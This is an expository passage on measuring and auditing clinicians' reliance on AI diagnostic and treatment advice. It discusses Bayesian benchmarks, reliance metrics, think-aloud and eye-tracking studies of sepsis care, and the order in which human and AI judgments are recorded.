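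When the doctor has seen no streak and the tool still flags the scan, the flag is stronger evidence than the developer's figures suggest. The likelihood ratio is 10.5, so a doctor whose estimate was 30% for other reasons should raise it to 82%. To calculate the warranted revision, an auditor therefore needs the tool's record among patients whom clinicians had already judged similarly.

Dr. Dahl still has a reason to follow the tool against her own plan even if she and the tool share evidence. Suppose her hospital compared 400 patients, and the tool picked an effective drug for 360 of them and the doctors for 320. If the tool and the doctors never failed on the same patient, the tool alone was right for 80 patients and the doctors alone for 40. If they failed together as often as possible, the tool alone was right for 40 and the doctors alone for none. So among patients for whom only one of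 them was right, the tool was right at least two-thirds of the time.

### Radiologists who gave probabilities with and without AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how closely 227 professional radiologists came to this benchmark. The radiologists diagnosed past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system using chest X-rays. They used a slider to give the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The Craiova residents had given five-point scores, which could not be read as probabilities.

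The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which gave its own probability for each abnormality. The researchers showed radiologists the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. CheXpert did not use the history, and the researchers told the radiologists so.

The experiment had three versions. In the first, 159 radiologists read different patients under each condition. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The second and third versions show what the same radiologist thought about the same patient with and without advice.

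Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference standard. An abnormality counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%, so the experiment measured agreement with experts, as the Craiova study did. The main results concern two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a statistical combination of its probabilities with the radiologists' own would have scored 0.88. Most radiologists therefore could have benefited from the advice. When they could see the AI's probabilities, the average gap between its estimates and theirs shrank by 18.3%, but their average accuracy did not improve. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

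The average effect combined gains and losses. The AI helped radiologists when it confidently predicted that an abnormality was absent, and when they had been unsure on their own. It made them less accurate when its estimate was in the middle of the range, or when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. Extra information is never harmful on average when people apply Bayes' rule correctly, so the radiologists must have been using the AI's estimates incorrectly.

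### Too little weight and double counting

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and his co-authors fitted this equation to the radiologists' answers:

log odds with AI = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate + d × log odds without AI

A clinician who updates perfectly has b = 1 and d = 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for the evidence she has already seen. If 4.5 is the right ratio for the clot and the doctor who went from 30% to 95% has a d of 1, her b is about 2.5.

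For the radiologists, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so they gave the AI's estimates much less weight, relative to their own, than those estimates deserved. With those weights, the doctor in the clot example would go from 30% to only 41% and would not treat. The researchers call this pattern "automation neglect" and use "automation bias" for the opposite case, in which b is larger than d. That differs from the usual meaning of automation bias, since a radiologist could give the AI too little weight and still look less carefully at the X-ray because the AI was there.

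The radiologists' second mistake was double counting, treating the AI's estimate as independent of their own. The researchers compared three versions of the equation, and the one that assumed this independence fitted the data much better than the two that allowed for overlap between the estimates.

Double counting can even move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a cloudy patch and puts the chance at 70%. The AI analyses the same patch and puts it at 40%. On its own, the AI's estimate is evidence for the abnormality because it is twice the usual rate. But if the AI usually gives more than 40% when such a patch is the abnormality, its estimate should make the radiologist less sure. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, although the researchers calculated that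 they should have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how someone would do if they ignored the overlap but otherwise used Bayes' rule correctly. Error here is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the reference standard, and it averaged 0.22 across the experiment.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI |
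|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but no further than warranted | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Multiplied by their shares, the gains and losses nearly cancel, which explains how the AI could affect so many readings without changing average accuracy.

The two mistakes can also cancel out within a single decision. A doctor who sees the streak, counts it twice and gives the tool too little weight ends up at 41%, close to the 40% the advice warranted. With a second patient, whom she put at 30% without seeing a streak, the same habits would again take her to 41%, but the advice warranted 82%. An auditor who checked only the first patient would think she had used the advice correctly.

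These weights describe the radiologists as a group. Individuals differed widely, and 48% were more accurate with the AI than without it. The benchmark is also an estimate, because the researchers could not observe what a radiologist had noticed in an image and used the probabilities she reported for several abnormalities as a proxy.

Other evidence gives the finding some support. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds automation neglect in another experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations. Penda's clinical officers also erred mostly by not using good advice. Experiments with planted errors do not contradict this, because a clinician who gives all advice modest weight will still follow some of the wrong advice.

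Later research with the same radiologists suggests that it is hard to predict whose revisions need checking. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Yu and colleagues in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit from the AI. In a 2026 paper by Daniel Martin, radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from the AI.

Agarwal and his co-authors conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to update their judgments better, a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. In an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), one of those co-authors, Pranav Rajpurkar, and Eric Topol similarly argued for a clear separation between the roles of AI systems and radiologists.

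Such a division of labour would complicate an audit. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), who study how to design these arrangements, suggest that people may change their expectations about how difficult their cases are. A radiologist who knows that the AI keeps the easy X-rays may start each reading expecting a higher probability of disease. The AI's likelihood ratio may also differ between the cases she receives and the full range of patients, so an auditor would have to estimate it again for those cases.

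### Simpler measures on eight decisions

Few hospitals have the data for a Bayesian benchmark, so most studies use simpler measures. *Under what influence* (2026), by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, reviews many of them. The invented table below shows how the main ones work. For each of eight patients, a doctor estimates the chance of a clot before and after seeing a tool's estimate, and she treats anyone above 50%.

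| Patient | First estimate | Tool | Final estimate | Clot? | Weight of advice | Doctor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% | 70% | Yes | 0.75 | Correct switch |
| 2 | 40% | 80% | 70% | No | 0.75 | Incorrect switch |
| 3 | 30% | 80% | 55% | Yes | 0.50 | Correct switch |
| 4 | 20% | 70% | 30% | Yes | 0.20 | Kept a wrong decision |
| 5 | 70% | 20% | 60% | No | 0.20 | Kept a wrong decision |
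| 6 | 80% | 30% | 70% | Yes | 0.20 | Kept a right decision |
| 7 | 60% | 90% | 90% | Yes | 1.00 | Agreed from the start |
| 8 | 10% | 20% | 10% | No | 0.00 | Agreed from the start |

**Weight of advice** is the distance the doctor moved divided by the distance from her first estimate to the advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For patient 3, she moved 25 of the 50 points towards the tool, so the weight is 0.50. Her average over the eight patients is 0.45. Campagner and colleagues' printed formula leaves out the direction of the move, so a doctor who went 10 points away from the advice would get the same score as one who went 10 points towards it. An auditor should keep the plus and minus signs.

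Weight of advice is of little use for yes-or-no decisions, where a doctor who disagrees with the tool can only score 0 or 1. It also fails when the doctor and the tool agree exactly, because it divides by the distance between their estimates, which is then zero. Yet agreement can warrant a large change in confidence. If 30% of such patients have a clot, and the doctor and the tool each reach 70% from entirely separate evidence, the combined probability is 93%, but it stays at 70% if they used the same evidence. An auditor therefore cannot use the measure to judge whether a rise in confidence like Dr. Adeyemi's was warranted.

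The **switch rate** is the share of initial disagreements in which the doctor adopts the tool's answer. She disagreed with the tool about patients 1 to 6 and switched for the first three, so her rate is 3 out of 6, or 50%. Patients 7 and 8 don't count because she agreed with the tool from the start, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) notes that such agreement does not clearly indicate reliance.

The switch rate treats good and bad switches alike. Two of this doctor's switches were correct and one was incorrect. Schemmer and colleagues turned such counts into a pair of measures, whose definitions *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces. **Relative AI reliance** covers cases in which the clinician was wrong at first and the advice was right:

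correct switches / (correct switches + wrong decisions kept)

This doctor scores 2 / (2 + 2), or 0.5. **Relative self-reliance** covers cases in which she was right at first and the advice was wrong:

right decisions kept / (right decisions kept + incorrect switches)

Here she scores 1 / (1 + 1), also 0.5. An auditor needs both figures because a doctor who copied the tool every time would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while one who never looked at it would score the reverse.

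Together they also account for the doctor's final accuracy. She and the tool were both right at first about two of the eight patients. Only she was right about another two, and she kept half of those answers. Only the tool was right about the remaining four, and she adopted half of its answers. She therefore made 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 right decisions, compared with four before the advice. Copying the tool every time would have given her six.

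Campagner and colleagues point out that ratios like these use only part of the data, which makes them less precise. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of 1,000 decisions and a tool in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Relative AI reliance would then be based on 180 decisions and relative self-reliance on 80. If the doctor and the tool tend to make the same mistakes, both numbers would be smaller.

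An auditor comparing studies also has to check their terms, because studies can use different names for the same kind of revision. When a clinician drops a wrong answer for correct advice, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls it "correct AI reliance", while Campagner and colleagues call it "beneficial over-reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, finds little research on whether they are valid across different fields.

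Campagner and colleagues applied their own set of measures to four studies of medical diagnosis, with 330 practitioners and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians' final decisions agreed with the AI in up to 81% of cases. To estimate how much of this agreement the AI had produced, the researchers scored agreement before and after the advice and subtracted the first score from the second. The largest difference was 0.27, in a study of X-rays.

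In a study of MRI scans, clinicians whose first answer was wrong mostly did not follow correct advice. Across all decisions, the odds of keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice were 6.94 times the odds of giving up a wrong answer for correct advice. If both outcomes were uncommon, relative AI reliance would be only about 0.13.

### Which measures reward luck

Patients 1 and 2 in the table show the weakness of counting correct switches. For both patients, the doctor began at 40%, saw an estimate of 80% and ended at 70%. Only one patient had a clot, so the same revision counted as a correct switch for one and an incorrect switch for the other.

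*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes separate terms for two ways of judging reliance. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the advice turned out to be right in that case, and strategy-graded reliance depends on whether following it was a sensible strategy. Correct switches, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are all graded by outcome, so a lucky decision can score as well as a sound one. If Dr. Evans's patient turns out not to be allergic and ciprofloxacin would have failed, his unchecked order counts as a correct switch.

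Weight of advice and the switch rate ignore the outcome, so they don't credit a clinician for luck. They also don't show whether she used good judgment, because a weight of 0.75 may be far too much for one tool and too little for another. The Bayesian benchmark evaluates her strategy, as long as it includes only the evidence that she had or could easily have found.

Grading by outcome can be unfair to careful clinicians even over many decisions, when luck evens out. Suppose a hundred doctors each give up their own plan to follow a tool that is right for nine in ten such patients, and nothing in the record shows which patients are the exceptions. About ten of the switches will be incorrect. If the original plans for those ten patients were right, the group's relative self-reliance is zero, even though every doctor had the same good reason to switch as Dr. Dahl.

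An auditor with many decisions can at least separate a clinician's willingness to follow advice from her ability to tell good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this with signal detection theory. It starts with how often people adopt correct advice after a wrong first answer and how often they adopt incorrect advice after a right one. Suppose these rates are 84% and 50% for one doctor and 50% and 16% for another. The theory's usual measure of discrimination converts both rates into standard deviations on a bell curve and subtracts the second from the first. Both doctors score about 1, where zero means a doctor cannot tell good advice from bad, so they differ only in how readily they accept advice.

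With the 180 and 80 decisions from the earlier example, the first doctor would finish with about 34 more right answers than the second, even though she adopts half of the incorrect advice, which might look like automation bias. A doctor accepts advice too readily only if she does so more often than the tool's record supports. The doctor in the table adopted correct advice in two of four cases and incorrect advice in one of two, so she did not distinguish between them, but six cases are far too few to judge her by.

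Overall scores can hide this distinction. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice increased "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points with one way of presenting the advice and 3.8 with another. But people corrected the AI's mistakes in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. With explanations, people followed the advice more often, and most of it was good, but they did not become measurably better at spotting bad advice.

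Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people decide well only if they make the answer easier to check. A highlighted route through a maze lets anyone confirm that the maze has a solution, but a list of the factors that influenced a prediction usually leaves the user unable to tell whether the prediction is right. In the antibiotic example, Dr. Brandt's tool mentioned the creatinine level, which she could check.

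### When nobody recorded a first judgment

All these calculations except simple agreement require the clinician's judgment without the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which compares people with an optimal combination of their own predictions and the AI's, assumes researchers have that unaided judgment, but they often don't because many systems display the advice together with the case.

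In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) estimate the missing unaided judgments statistically. They asked 60 online workers to sort 256 noisy pictures into 16 categories, such as cars, dogs and chairs. Each person saw three quarters of the pictures with an AI's suggestions already on the screen and the rest without. The researchers therefore knew how people did on each picture without help, although nobody answered the same picture both ways.

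Let u be the chance that a person would have been right without the AI, and let a be the chance that she switches to the AI's answer when she disagrees with it. When the AI is right, her chance of a right final answer is

u + (1 − u)a

The algebra is the same as in the concordance formula for Cedars-Sinai, but here the researchers have data to estimate u. If people get a kind of picture right 60% of the time on their own and 80% of the time with correct suggestions, then a is 0.20 / 0.40, or 0.5, which means they adopt half of the correct suggestions they initially disagree with.

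The full model estimates *u* from each person's skill and each picture's difficulty. It also infers how confident the person would have been, and lets *a* vary with that confidence and with the AI's confidence and accuracy.

To test the model, the researchers had 75 other people give their own answers before seeing the AI's. These people switched answers in much the same pattern as the model had inferred for the first group, though the exact rates differed somewhat. In both groups, people took advice more often when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate overall.

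The method assumes that people of equal skill tend to give the same answers to the same picture. It also assumes that a person who disagrees with the AI either keeps her own answer or takes the AI's, so the model cannot represent the compromise that Dr. Parker might reach over the clot in the lung. A third assumption is that the advice does not affect how she forms her own view. This would be false for clinicians who search less because a tool is present, as the students with faulty prescribing software did.

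The model also assumes that people's unaided mistakes are spread evenly over the 15 wrong categories, which makes copied mistakes fairly easy to recognize. If u is 0.6 and a is 0.5, about 95% of the people who give the AI's wrong answer have switched to it under the model. With only two possible answers, the figure would be 43%, because many people would have made the same mistake alone. Medical decisions are often closer to the two-answer case. Even when many diagnoses are possible, doctors' mistakes tend to cluster on a few plausible ones.

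Boidot, who tested a later model on the same data, thinks the way Tejeda and colleagues represent reliance still needs refinement to explain some unexpected results. *Mix and Match* instead treats a population as a mixture of types of decision-maker and infers the types from their decisions with AI. Separating the types matters because an average of 0.5 for *a* can hide some people who always take the advice and others who never do.

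Even if every assumption holds, the method, like a planted-error experiment, describes groups better than single decisions. If 60% of people would be right without advice and 80% are right with correct advice, then 20 of every 80 right answers came from people who switched, so the chance that any particular right answer was due to the advice is one in four.

A hospital could use the method for X-rays or other stored images by asking some of its clinicians to read a sample without the AI. It would need several unaided readings of each image to estimate its difficulty; a typical picture in the experiment by Tejeda and colleagues had 15. Nobody can repeat a bedside examination as it was that day, so for those patients the hospital would have to estimate u from other patients and assume that their cases were equally difficult.

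## Intensive care clinicians observed while they decide

Researchers can study how a particular clinician uses AI advice by asking her to think aloud while she decides, or by recording where she looks. Two research groups have done this with clinicians who treat sepsis in intensive care.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It often lowers blood pressure, which doctors raise with intravenous fluids or vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. Too much of either can harm the patient, and nobody knows the best doses for an individual. An auditor therefore rarely has a reference standard for these decisions and has to look at how the clinician reached them.

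### Thinking aloud about four patients

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 clinicians from an American hospital system to treat four patients on a screen during a video call. The patients had invented names, but their vital signs, laboratory results and earlier treatments came from real hospital records. The clinicians said what they were thinking as they worked.

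The clinicians treated the first patient without advice. For the other three, they saw recommendations from "Sepsis-AI", a version of a well-known model, the AI Clinician. The model sorts patients into 750 states and, for each state, picks the combination of fluid and vasopressor doses that it estimates will save the most lives. For the second patient, the clinicians saw only a written recommendation. For the third, they also saw which measurements had most influenced the model's assessment of the patient. For the fourth, they saw a chart of five possible treatments, with the model's score for each and how often doctors had chosen it for similar patients.

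The advice gave exact doses, but the clinicians recorded only whether to start or increase each treatment, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged. The researchers chose moments when the model recommended a different treatment from the one doctors had most often given to similar patients. Nobody had tested whether following the model's advice improves survival.

The sessions produced 12.6 hours of speech. The researchers divided each transcript by patient so they could compare what a clinician said about a patient with the treatment she chose. Two of them then labelled each part with 23 codes covering whether the clinician engaged with each aspect of the recommendation and why she accepted or rejected it. They discussed any disagreements, then grouped clinicians whose codes were similar.

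### From ignoring the advice to negotiating with it

Each clinician made three decisions with the AI. The last column of this table is what remains after subtracting the two columns before it.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions with AI | Not influenced | Changed fully to match the advice | Influenced in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignore** | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| **Negotiate** | 12 | 36 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
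| **Consider** | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| **Trust** | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | 24 | 72 | 45 | 12 | 15 |

Clinicians in the Ignore group kept their own plans, but the advice could still affect their confidence. One physician gave fluids as planned, yet said that a recommendation for vasopressors "made me question more than I would've". This physician had more doubt but made the same decision, the reverse of Dr. Adeyemi's case.

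The three clinicians in the Consider group either followed the whole recommendation, which they did when they were unsure, or dismissed it. The two in the Trust group accepted at least part of every recommendation. One of them saw that a treatment had a high score, took this to mean that patients had done better with it, and said, "I'm gonna have to go with that". Nobody had shown that following the model's scores led to better outcomes, so the score alone was a weak reason to change a treatment.

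Half of the clinicians negotiated, accepting parts of a recommendation and changing or postponing others. One agreed that a patient needed fluids and was willing to let the AI set the amount. Another did not object to a vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours. A third would have tried fluids if working alone, but was comfortable following the AI because the choice was "a coin toss anyway".

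Seniority did not explain the patterns. Both clinicians in the Trust group and five of the seven in the Ignore group were attending physicians, the most senior role in the study.

One negotiated decision, by an attending physician with five to ten years of intensive care experience, went as follows.

1. The physician wanted to put a patient back on vasopressors.
2. The chart of alternative treatments showed that few doctors had done this for similar patients.
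3. The physician reconsidered the patient's blood pressure, which was low and falling, and decided that she needed "something modestly aggressive".
4. The physician gave fluids instead.

The details fit a 63-year-old patient whom the study calls Victoria Thompson. The AI recommended giving her more fluids and leaving her vasopressors unchanged, and most of the attending physicians who treated her without the AI chose the same. The transcript shows that this physician had planned something else, but an auditor who saw only the final treatment would probably conclude that the physician had made the usual decision and didn't need the AI.

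It also suggests that other doctors' choices influenced the physician more than the model's score did, although the chart displayed both. If so, the physician deferred to common practice after checking that it made sense for this patient's blood pressure.

### Matching the advice without being influenced by it

Clinicians chose the same directions as the AI for both treatments in about 42% of the decisions they made with it (roughly 30 of 72), compared with 33% of the decisions they made before seeing any advice. By the formula used for Cedars-Sinai, the advice appears to have turned about 13% of would-be disagreements, or about six decisions, into agreements.

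In the transcripts, by contrast, the coders found 12 decisions that clinicians changed completely to match the advice and another 15 that the advice partly influenced. The formula ignores partial changes and assumes that advice never moves anyone away from agreement. Its starting figure of 33% is also uncertain because it comes from only 24 decisions. Clinicians always made those decisions first, so they may also have changed their approach as they got used to the task.

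Recording only whether fluids were increased or decreased also hides differences in amount. The AI sometimes recommended just 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which one physician compared to "sprinkling water on her". A clinician who gave a litre instead would still have been recorded as matching a recommendation to increase fluids.

### How AI information entered at different stages

In a later study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined clinicians' individual thoughts instead of sorting the clinicians into groups. They asked 25 fellows (doctors in specialist training) to think aloud about four complicated sepsis patients. Each fellow treated one patient without AI and three with different AI displays, which drew on the records of the 100 most similar past patients. The displays combined eight kinds of information, including a risk score, an unusual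 feature of the case, how often doctors had chosen a plan, and a recommended plan.

The researchers coded each relevant thought as a hypothesis about the patient, an uncertainty or a plan. They also noted which AI information the fellow had just seen and whether the fellow kept or dropped the thought. The table below shows how they coded one fellow's decision about Richard Sullivan, a man in his 70s who was receiving two vasopressors and may have had too much fluid in his body.

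| Thought | When it arose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure and weak kidneys make it harder to give fluids | Before looking at the AI | Led to the plan below |
| Give no fluids | Before looking at the AI | Kept |
| Stop the second vasopressor | Before looking at the AI | Dropped |
| Give diuretics, drugs that remove fluid | After the AI predicted lower mortality with them | Adopted |
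| Continue both vasopressors | While trying out plans in the AI display | Adopted, because there was no hurry to stop one |

An auditor who compared the final order with the AI's preferred plan would see that the fellow followed the plan on diuretics. The coding shows that doing so also led the fellow to reverse a decision about another drug.

Sivaraman and colleagues identified eleven ways in which AI information influenced reasoning in the transcripts. Some occurred early, when a display merely mentioned a plan. Among the 19 fellows whose display mentioned diuretics for Richard, 12 considered them, and nine of those 12 gave them. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 7% of the time, so the finding is only suggestive.

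Other information changed the fellows' assessment of the patient before they settled on a plan. For one patient, Deborah Walker, a display flagged a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids, but her notes recorded a recent heart scan that showed no such disease. Four of the five fellows who saw the flag looked for more evidence and concluded that she could tolerate more fluids.

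Later in the process, fellows used the AI to compare plans they were already considering. Many were undecided between fluids and vasopressors for Esther Goldberg, a woman in her 80s. All those who saw that most doctors had withheld vasopressors from similar patients gave her fluids.

### Why accept or reject is too coarse

Deborah's case shows that information from an AI can influence a decision even when the clinician doesn't follow the AI. The warning about her heart prompted a search that made the fellows more willing to give fluids, although the AI would have advised against giving them. This would appear as a rejection in a log of accepted and rejected advice, even though the AI had helped the fellows resolve a contradiction in her medical record.

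All six fellows who saw a recommendation to withdraw Richard's second vasopressor gradually accepted it, but most of the fellows who saw other displays, or none, reached a similar assessment. The six fellows' acceptance therefore doesn't show that they relied on the AI.

Fellows also adapted recommendations to their own way of practising. When the AI suggested a second vasopressor for Deborah, one fellow preferred to give fluids first and add the drug only if she did not respond. This decision would look like a rejection in the orders at that moment, but like acceptance if the fellow added the drug two hours later.

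Sometimes the AI made no recommendation to accept or reject. It found no significant difference in predicted mortality between the vasopressor options for Deborah, and some fellows took this as reassurance that they could follow their usual practice. Doctors call such a balance between treatments equipoise.

That reassurance may have been unwarranted. Suppose two treatments have true death rates of 30% and 20%, and 50 similar patients received each. A standard statistical test would miss this large difference about four times in five. A display of "no difference" based on so few patients can therefore make a clinician more comfortable with the worse treatment. To judge whether the rise in confidence was justified, an auditor would need to know how many patients the AI had compared.

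### What physicians looked at after unsafe advice

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a paper on chest X-rays, argues for recording gaze because whether people adopted the AI's advice does not show whether they went back to the original evidence. A group at Imperial College London used eye tracking in a study of 38 intensive care physicians in a mock hospital room. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) report the treatment decisions in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, and Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report the eye tracking in more detail in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*.

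Each physician saw six simulated sepsis patients. The room contained a mannequin, a working vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The physician examined the patient and prescribed doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. A large screen then displayed an AI recommendation with four explanations, and the physician could change the doses. The physician also said whether she would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

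The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and the two unsafe ones contained extreme doses of one or both treatments. The first recommendation was always safe, so that the physicians would not distrust the system from the start.

Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The summary of Festor and colleagues' paper gives a rejection rate of 92% for unsafe advice, but this includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion without saying they would stop the recommendation. Asking for help was probably a good response, but an auditor should record it separately because it leaves the decision open.

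Physicians changed at least one dose in 105 of the 228 cases. Weight of advice, which measures how far they moved towards the recommended dose as a proportion of the gap, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. However, vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 units after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Moving a fifth of the way towards an extreme dose changes treatment more than moving the same proportion towards a sensible dose, so even a modest weight of advice can be dangerous when the advice is far off. The physicians most influenced by unsafe recommendations tended to ask for a second opinion.

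The researchers recorded gaze with glasses that had one camera facing the room and two facing the eyes. Software combined the images to estimate where the physician was looking. Tags around the room marked the boundaries of the screen, chart, monitor and mannequin. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes hold still on one place. They obtained usable recordings from 19 of the 38 physicians.

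| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Average fixations on the whole AI screen** | 704 | 962 |
| **Average fixations on an explanation** | 75 | 94 |

The extra attention to the screen was statistically significant and went mostly to the recommendation. The difference of about 25% in attention to the explanations could be due to chance, but Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few physicians to rule out a real increase.

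There was no evidence that looking at the explanations helped physicians reject unsafe advice, and no clear link between the number of eye fixations and how far the AI moved a physician's dose. However, the experiment was a weak test of whether good explanations can help. Each patient's explanations were identical for the safe and unsafe recommendations, so physicians could not use them to tell which doses were unsafe.

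Physicians did not look at the chart, monitor or mannequin significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues take this to mean that the physicians did not go back to investigate what was wrong. Their rejections were not necessarily careless, since they had just examined the patient and some of the errors were obvious. One unsafe recommendation would have greatly increased the vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. A physician could recognize that mistake from memory, just as Dr. Dahl could judge her tool's advice from the record she had already read.

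Physicians did not look more at the explanations they rated as more useful, so neither their ratings nor their final doses could have replaced the gaze recordings.

### What speech and gaze leave out

Thinking aloud may change the decision it is meant to reveal. Nagendran and colleagues point out that it adds mental work and can alter how people approach a task. In the 2026 study, the researchers asked the fellows to explain their reasoning as if the interviewer were a trainee shadowing them. Explaining a decision to a trainee may make a doctor more careful, or encourage her to give textbook reasons for a choice she made by instinct. It also goes beyond reporting thoughts as they occur, which Ericsson and Simon considered the most reliable kind of report. Neither study included clinicians who treated the same patients in silence, so we can't tell how much speaking affected the results.

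Experienced clinicians also recognize patterns without putting them into words. In three of the 21 decisions in the Ignore group, the clinician said nothing about the recommendation, although it was clearly visible. The coders counted these decisions as uninfluenced, but the recommendation could have influenced clinicians who didn't mention it. Comparing groups can reveal such influences. The fellows who saw diuretics on the screen gave differing accounts of the AI's role, but comparing them with fellows who saw no AI suggests that the mention of diuretics itself influenced them.

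Gaze recordings do not depend on what physicians choose to say, but they do not show whether physicians understand what they are looking at. A physician may stare at a recommendation because it alarms her, because it persuades her, or because she cannot work out the units. Gaze measures can also conflict. Physicians looked at the AI screen far more than its size would predict, which suggests interest. But they blinked about 20 times a minute while looking at it, compared with six for the paper chart, and frequent blinking usually indicates less concentration.

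All these studies were small, and their settings left out parts of real care. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the 2023 study said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or how the patient's blood pressure responds to raising the legs. One would have used such tests to settle a disagreement with the AI, but could not on a video call. In the Imperial study, senior doctors made up 32% of the eye-tracking sample, compared with 55% of all participants. The 83% stopping rate is probably higher than it would be for subtle errors, because the unsafe recommendations were deliberately extreme.

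### Observations that could become log fields

Hospitals could not routinely ask clinicians to think aloud or wear cameras that film patients and staff. But ordinary software could record some of the behaviour these studies found.

| Observed behaviour | What the software could record |
|---|---|
| Accepting one treatment and rejecting another | The recommended and ordered dose of each drug, separately |
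| Postponing part of the advice | The time of each later order, and any condition attached to it |
| Trying out several plans | Each plan selected in the tool, and what the tool displayed in response |
| Following common practice instead of a recommendation | Whether the screen showed other doctors' choices, a risk score or a recommended plan |
| Asking for help | The time of the request for a second opinion, and the reply |

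The record of which plans clinicians select could be especially informative. In the 2026 study, one fellow entered a plan to stop fluids and give diuretics, and the display then showed that almost no doctors had done this for similar patients. The fellow began to consider other ways to deal with the excess fluid. The record would capture the original plan and the information that cast doubt on it, even if the fellow said nothing. It could still mislead, because clinicians may select a plan out of curiosity.

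Audits need to cover a longer period when doctors postpone acting on advice. Suppose the AI recommends fluids and a vasopressor at noon. The doctor orders only fluids at 12:05, then adds the vasopressor at 14:10. An audit that stops at 12:05 would record partial rejection, while one that continues until 16:00 would record full acceptance. If the patient's blood pressure was still low at 14:00, that reading may have prompted the second order, as the culture result did for Dr. Costa. The auditor would need the 14:00 reading and, ideally, the condition the doctor set at 12:05, such as "add a vasopressor if the pressure has not risen in two hours".

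## Recording a first judgment before showing the advice

The simplest way to find out what a clinician thought before she saw the advice is to have her record her judgment first, as radiologists using Vara MG do. But committing to an answer may change what she does next. Researchers call it measurement reactivity when people change their behaviour because somebody records it. A hospital that adds this step to measure how often its doctors defer to the advice may make them defer less often.

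### Veterinary radiologists who answered before or after seeing the AI

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 findings. Eleven saw the AI's results with the X-ray. The other eight answered first, then pressed a button to reveal the AI's results, and could change their answers. The AI gave a percentage for each finding, and a red triangle marked every finding at 60% or above. The reference standard was the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the same images earlier.

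The researchers balanced the two groups for experience and for previous work labelling images for AI, but they do not say that they assigned people at random.

| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| **Final answers that matched the AI** | 91% | 89% |
| **Final answers that were correct** | 91% | 90% |
| **Flagged findings reported as present** | 71% | 65% |
| **Images for which the radiologist found the AI useful** | 36% | 17% |

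The groups look almost identical in the first two rows, partly because most findings were absent from most dogs. Someone who always answered "absent" would have matched the AI in 89% of answers and been right in 93%, which is better than either group.

The red triangle had a clearer effect. Findings that the AI rated 60–65% likely had a triangle and those it rated 55–59% likely did not, although the probabilities were almost the same. Radiologists who saw the AI's advice from the start reported 48% of the findings with a triangle and 20% of those without. Radiologists who answered before seeing the advice reported 40% and 25%. This second group rarely changed an answer, so much of their 15-point difference probably came from the X-rays themselves. The first group's larger difference, 28 points, suggests that the triangle influenced them.

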